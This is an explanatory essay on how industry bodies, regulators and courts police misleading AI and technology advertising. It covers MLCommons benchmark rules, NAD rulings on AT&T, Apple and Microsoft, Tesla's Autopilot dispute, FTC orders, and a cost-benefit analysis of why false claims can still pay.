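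MLCommons is stricter about AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chatbots and similar systems. The *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow a company to quote its official grade, such as "Very Good", but forbid anyone to publish results from the practice tests. This stops a developer from repeating a practice test until it gets a good grade and then advertising that grade. The ban would also apply to a critic who wanted to publish a bad practice result. MLCommons might struggle to enforce it against that critic through trademark law alone, because American law generally lets people use a trademark to refer truthfully to the thing it names. It would have a better case against a member or anyone else who had agreed to its terms.

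### What happens to violators

Much of the checking happens before MLCommons publishes results. Submitting companies can inspect one another's results and code, and each must review at least one other submission. An objection must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. A committee then decides, by consensus or by vote, whether the challenged company must fix the problem. If the fix isn't good enough, the committee can ask the company to withdraw the result or move it to a division with looser rules.

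Competitors make good inspectors because they know the tricks and gain from exposing them. Kosher agencies watch one another in much the same way. But competitors have less reason to object to a trick they all use.

Members can also object to a result after publication. Under its 2024 rules, MLCommons treats a published result as non-compliant if correcting it would reduce performance by more than 5%. At least four working group chairs screen the objection. If they think it has merit, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest.

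The procedure for misleading advertisements is simpler, and people outside MLCommons can also use it. They write to the executive director and the chairs of the relevant working group, who decide whether the firm has broken the rules and ask it to correct any violation. If these officials and the firm can't agree, the working group can vote. Once MLCommons notifies the firm, the firm has three business days to take down the offending material. MLCommons can also require a public correction, criticise the firm publicly, bar it from submitting results or permanently mark its results as non-compliant.

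A ban could hurt a chipmaker whose customers expect to see MLPerf scores, but it would have little effect on a firm that has never submitted a result and only advertises unverified ones. Against such a firm, MLCommons would have to rely on public criticism or a trademark suit.

It's hard to tell how well this works for advertising. MLCommons says in *Benchmark Suite Results* that it sometimes changes or invalidates published results, and it keeps a log of these changes. But it doesn't seem to have publicly named a firm for breaking the advertising rules. Firms may be following the rules, or MLCommons may be settling violations privately.

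### AT&T's "5G Evolution"

The National Advertising Division (NAD), which reviewed the baby monitor, recommends changes to advertisements, usually after a competitor complains. It has no mark to withdraw and can't fine anyone. When a company refuses to take part or to follow a recommendation, NAD's parent organisation, BBB National Programs, refers the case to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which considers whether to act.

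One of NAD's best-known cases concerned a term the industry had already defined. In 2017 the American phone company AT&T began calling an improved version of its 4G network "5G Evolution". In early 2019 some of its customers' phones began to show "5GE" at the top of the screen. Sprint, a competitor, sued that February but settled in April, and AT&T kept the label.

T-Mobile, another competitor, complained to NAD about "5G Evolution" and a longer version, "5G Evolution, The First Step to 5G". NAD recommended that AT&T drop both, and AT&T appealed to the National Advertising Review Board. The Board's panels usually have five members, a majority of whom (three) come from companies that advertise.

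BBB National Programs' *After Appeal, NARB Recommends AT&T Discontinue '5G Evolution'* (2020) reports that the panel ruled against AT&T in May 2020. Nobody disputed that the network wasn't 5G, so the question was whether customers would think it was. The panel didn't think the word "Evolution" would make the difference clear. The "E" in LTE, the usual 4G technology, already stands for "evolution", so customers might conclude that AT&T's network had already evolved into 5G. The panel thought "The First Step to 5G" could also mislead, because customers might expect a 5G network now and a better one later.

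AT&T disagreed but promised to comply, and stopped using the two phrases in its advertising. It kept the "5GE" symbol on phones. Fierce Network's *AT&T to stop using ‘5G Evolution’ in ads after unsuccessful appeal* explains that the decision covered only advertising, not the device itself.

AT&T used the name "5G Evolution" for about three years despite the technical definition of 5G, but that definition made the case much simpler once someone complained. The National Advertising Division (NAD) would have a harder time with a name like "AI Evolution", because the two sides would first have to argue about what counts as AI.

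### Apple, Microsoft and two fall detectors

NAD opens about a fifth of its cases itself, and some of its cases now concern AI. Katten's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* identifies only one 2025 decision in which NAD directly tested the technical evidence for an "AI-powered" claim. The other recent cases are mostly about what the AI can do or whether customers can use it yet.

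When the iPhone 16 went on sale, Apple put "Available Now" at the top of its web page for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, but it released several of the listed features in stages between October 2024 and March 2025. In BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025), the National Advertising Division (NAD) found that Apple lacked support for the claim when it first made it, and that small-print footnotes didn't fix the problem. Apple also told NAD that some new Siri features would be late. It permanently withdrew a video that showed them, so NAD didn't rule on that part. Apple disagreed with some of the findings but agreed to follow the recommendations.

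In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a class action over the same advertising, brought on behalf of the buyers of about 37 million devices. It did not admit wrongdoing. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) points out that the buyers' lawyers sued before NAD announced its decision, then quoted NAD's findings in an amended complaint. NAD's recommendations aren't binding, but its findings can help people who sue.

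The National Advertising Division (NAD) accepted Microsoft's claims that Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, could summarise and draft documents. But Microsoft also used the name "Copilot" for Business Chat, which couldn't create a document in another application without manual steps. NAD asked Microsoft to disclose such limits clearly, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025).

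NAD also objected to Microsoft's advertising that 67% of users said they were more productive after six weeks, 70% after ten weeks and 75% after more than ten. NAD thought the study supported a claim that users felt more productive, but not that they got more done. This distinction matters for any mark based on customer surveys, because people can enjoy using a tool that saves them no time. NAD recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose what the figures were based on. Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but agreed to follow it.

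*NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims* (Mon, 2026) describes NAD's inquiry into Kami Vision, which had advertised that its AI camera detected falls with 99% accuracy, "meaning no more false alerts". The company replied that it had stopped selling the system and would not repeat the claims, so NAD never examined them. People who already own the camera still don't know how accurate it is.

A 99% accuracy figure can mean several things. A camera that correctly judges 99% of 1,000 harmless movements a day, such as someone sitting down quickly, would still raise ten false alarms a day. A second company, SafelyYou, advertised a fall detector for care homes as having "over 99% accuracy" and being "proven to reduce falls". NAD closed that case in August 2026, and Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope* uses the decision to explain why calling a result "proven" doesn't always mean there is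 proof.

### Tesla and the driving levels

Tesla began selling "Autopilot" in the mid-2010s and added "Full Self-Driving Capability" in 2016. Both required the driver to watch the road, so they belonged at Level 2 of SAE's driving automation scale. But SAE has no mark to withdraw from a carmaker and doesn't police advertising.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) does have some power, because it licenses companies that make and sell cars in the state. In July 2022 it accused Tesla of misleading customers with the two names and with descriptions of what the cars could do. Tesla replied that it told drivers to stay alert, and that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting. It also argued that the Constitution protected its right to use them.

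The case against Tesla took more than three years to reach a decision. An administrative judge found that the company's marketing had been misleading and proposed a 30-day suspension of its licences to make and sell cars in California. The DMV adopted the findings in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to correct its marketing instead of suspending the licences.

In February 2026 the California DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state, and that the DMV would not suspend the company's licence. Tesla kept the more ambitious name "Full Self-Driving", to which it had already added "(Supervised)". That month Tesla went to court to overturn the finding that it had advertised falsely.

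A clear public scale therefore failed to restrain Tesla for about a decade, whereas the threat of a month without sales in a large market produced a change within weeks. The scale did help explain why a system that needs constant supervision isn't self-driving. A standards body can only recommend that distinction, but a regulator can enforce it if it is written into law. California passed such a law in 2022, which bans giving partly automated features names that would make a reasonable person think the car could drive itself.

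### The FTC on seals and AI claims

The FTC treats a seal as a claim that needs evidence. In its guides on environmental advertising, it warns companies not to imply that an independent body has certified a product when none has. Even an advertiser with a genuine certificate must have evidence for what the seal suggests to customers. A company that puts an "AI safety certified" logo on its product would therefore need to know what buyers take the logo to mean.

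The FTC has acted against both sellers and users of misleading seals. In 2011 it acted against the business behind "Tested Green", which sold environmental certificates for $189.95 or $549.95 without testing anything. In 2013 it settled with Ecobaby Organics, a mattress maker that had displayed a seal from a supposedly independent association it had set up itself. The FTC later brought a similar case against TRUSTe over skipped checks.

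Its recent AI orders mostly concern claims without a seal. Workado advertised its detector as 98% accurate at telling AI-written text from human writing, but Loeb & Loeb note that testing put the figure at 53%. A 2025 order barred the company from advertising the accuracy of its detectors without reliable evidence, but imposed no fine. A scheme for human-made books that had relied on the advertised figure would have accused authors of using AI almost at random.

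Cox Media Group and two other firms sold a marketing service called "Active Listening", which supposedly used AI to target advertisements at people based on what they said near their devices. The FTC (2026) finalised orders in August requiring the three firms to pay a total of $930,000 for deceiving their customers about the service. Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026) described the agency's challenge to marketing falsely sold as "AI-powered" as new territory.

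The FTC has limited power to take money from a company. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use the legal provision it had most often relied on to win refunds for consumers, so a first case can end with little more than an order to stop. But a company that violates a final order can owe more than $50,000 for each violation.

The agency's priorities also change. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews with its AI writing tool. The commissioners concluded that the complaint had not met the agency's standards. A scheme owner can't assume that the agency will keep pursuing the same kinds of claims when its commissioners change.

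British law treats displaying a quality mark without permission as always unfair, so the authorities don't have to prove that the mark changed what anyone bought. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without first going to court. EU law contains the same ban on unauthorised marks. Neither ban would help much against a company that prints only "AI-powered". Regulators would have to judge that phrase under the general rules on misleading claims.

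### Do private rules need a regulator behind them?

One view is that private rules work only because a regulator might otherwise step in. NAD can't make a company respond to a challenge. In December 2025 T-Mobile, which had used NAD successfully against AT&T, declined to take part when AT&T challenged its claim to have more 5G capacity than its competitors. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Will Refer T-Mobile to the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) shows that the strongest step NAD could take was to refer the matter to the FTC and state attorneys general.

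AT&T also caused problems for NAD. In October 2025, it ran a campaign about NAD's record of cases against T-Mobile, although NAD bans such promotion, and it sued when NAD's parent organisation told it to stop. AT&T and T-Mobile are two of the companies that use NAD most, so others with less interest in the system may be even harder to control. The chemical industry's early programme, which never expelled anyone, had similar trouble.

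NAD's defenders can point out that companies seldom refuse to cooperate. The case codes in BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) appear to show 12 referrals to government among 143 closed cases, or about 8%. The Review Board also upheld NAD in all eight appeals it decided that year. But these figures can't show why the other companies cooperated. Some may have feared the FTC, and others may have wanted NAD to take their own complaints seriously later.

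A better argument for private bodies is that they deal with small matters quickly. NAD aims to decide fast-track cases within 20 business days, and it handled 26 of them in 2025. In five of the ten decisions that NAD released in May 2025, the advertiser gave up its claims before any ruling, according to Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2025). MLCommons gives companies three business days to take down a misleading comparison. A regulator is unlikely to open a case because a chipmaker left "unverified" out of a footnote, but a few such omissions could make MLPerf scores useless to buyers.

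Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, went further and wrote that "Industry self-regulation is better for everyone than government regulation." That claim is too strong. It may be true for a missing footnote or an ambiguous phrase, where the advertiser cares about its reputation and a correction costs little. It's much less convincing for a company that makes most of its money from the false claim and so has no reason to take part in self-regulation.

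### What it costs to lie

Suppose a false claim earns a company $2 million and one in ten such claims is caught. The company loses money on average only if each claim caught costs it more than $20 million, ten times what the claim earned. If it only had to repay the $2 million, it would still gain an average of $1.8 million per claim.

Losing a mark rarely costs that much. If the mark adds $500,000 a year to the company's profits and the company needs two years to regain it, the loss is $1 million. With a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the expected loss is $100,000, against a gain of $2 million. Lying would be profitable even if the scheme caught every false claim, because the loss would be only half the gain.

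| Total loss when caught | Chance of being caught needed to deter a $2 million lie |
|---|---|
| $1 million (the mark) | No chance is high enough |
| $2 million (the whole gain) | Even certainty only cancels the gain |
| $5 million | More than 40% |
| $20 million | More than 10% |
| $50 million | More than 4% |

The threat of losing a mark can be enough to deter misuse if the firm can't trade without it. A kosher caterer that loses its certificate may lose nearly all its customers, and a maker of electrical goods that loses its UL mark may lose every shop that requires one. Firms don't yet depend in this way on marks for "AI-powered" or "human-made" claims.

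Public penalties don't always reach the required level either. If Cox Media Group had paid the whole $930,000 itself, and one false claim in ten led to such an order, the penalty would deter only claims worth less than $93,000 to the company. The maximum British fine would exceed $20 million only for a company with a turnover above $200 million. A settlement in January 2026 included a judgment of nearly $50 million against Growth Cave, which had falsely promised that its AI would automate almost all the work of running an online course. But one of its chief executives had to sell personal assets to help pay, and a large judgment deters a company less if it expects to have spent the money before it has to pay.

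Apple's settlement was much larger, but so were its possible gains from the advertising. The buyers' lawyers used a survey to estimate that the Siri advertising had added 5.5% to the price of a phone, or about $61 at an average price of $1,110. Across 37 million devices, that comes to $2.26 billion. The $250 million settlement is less than $7 per device, before any lawyers' fees. The estimate came from one side, and no court tested it. Apple argued that people buy iPhones for many reasons, and that any harm disappears once the promised features arrive. But even if the true figure were only a quarter of the estimate, Apple would have earned more from the advertising than it agreed to pay.

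The calculation also leaves out that executives can lose their jobs or go to prison, that customers may stop trusting the company, and that many people don't lie even when it would pay. But it still shows why speed matters. Suppose the $2 million comes in evenly over two years, and a private body catches half of all such claims after three months. The companies it catches keep $250,000 each, so the average gain from lying falls to $1.125 million. Lying still pays, because the private body only stops the claim. But to make lying unprofitable, a regulator would now need to impose a penalty of just over $2.25 million on each company caught, instead of a loss of more than $20 million.
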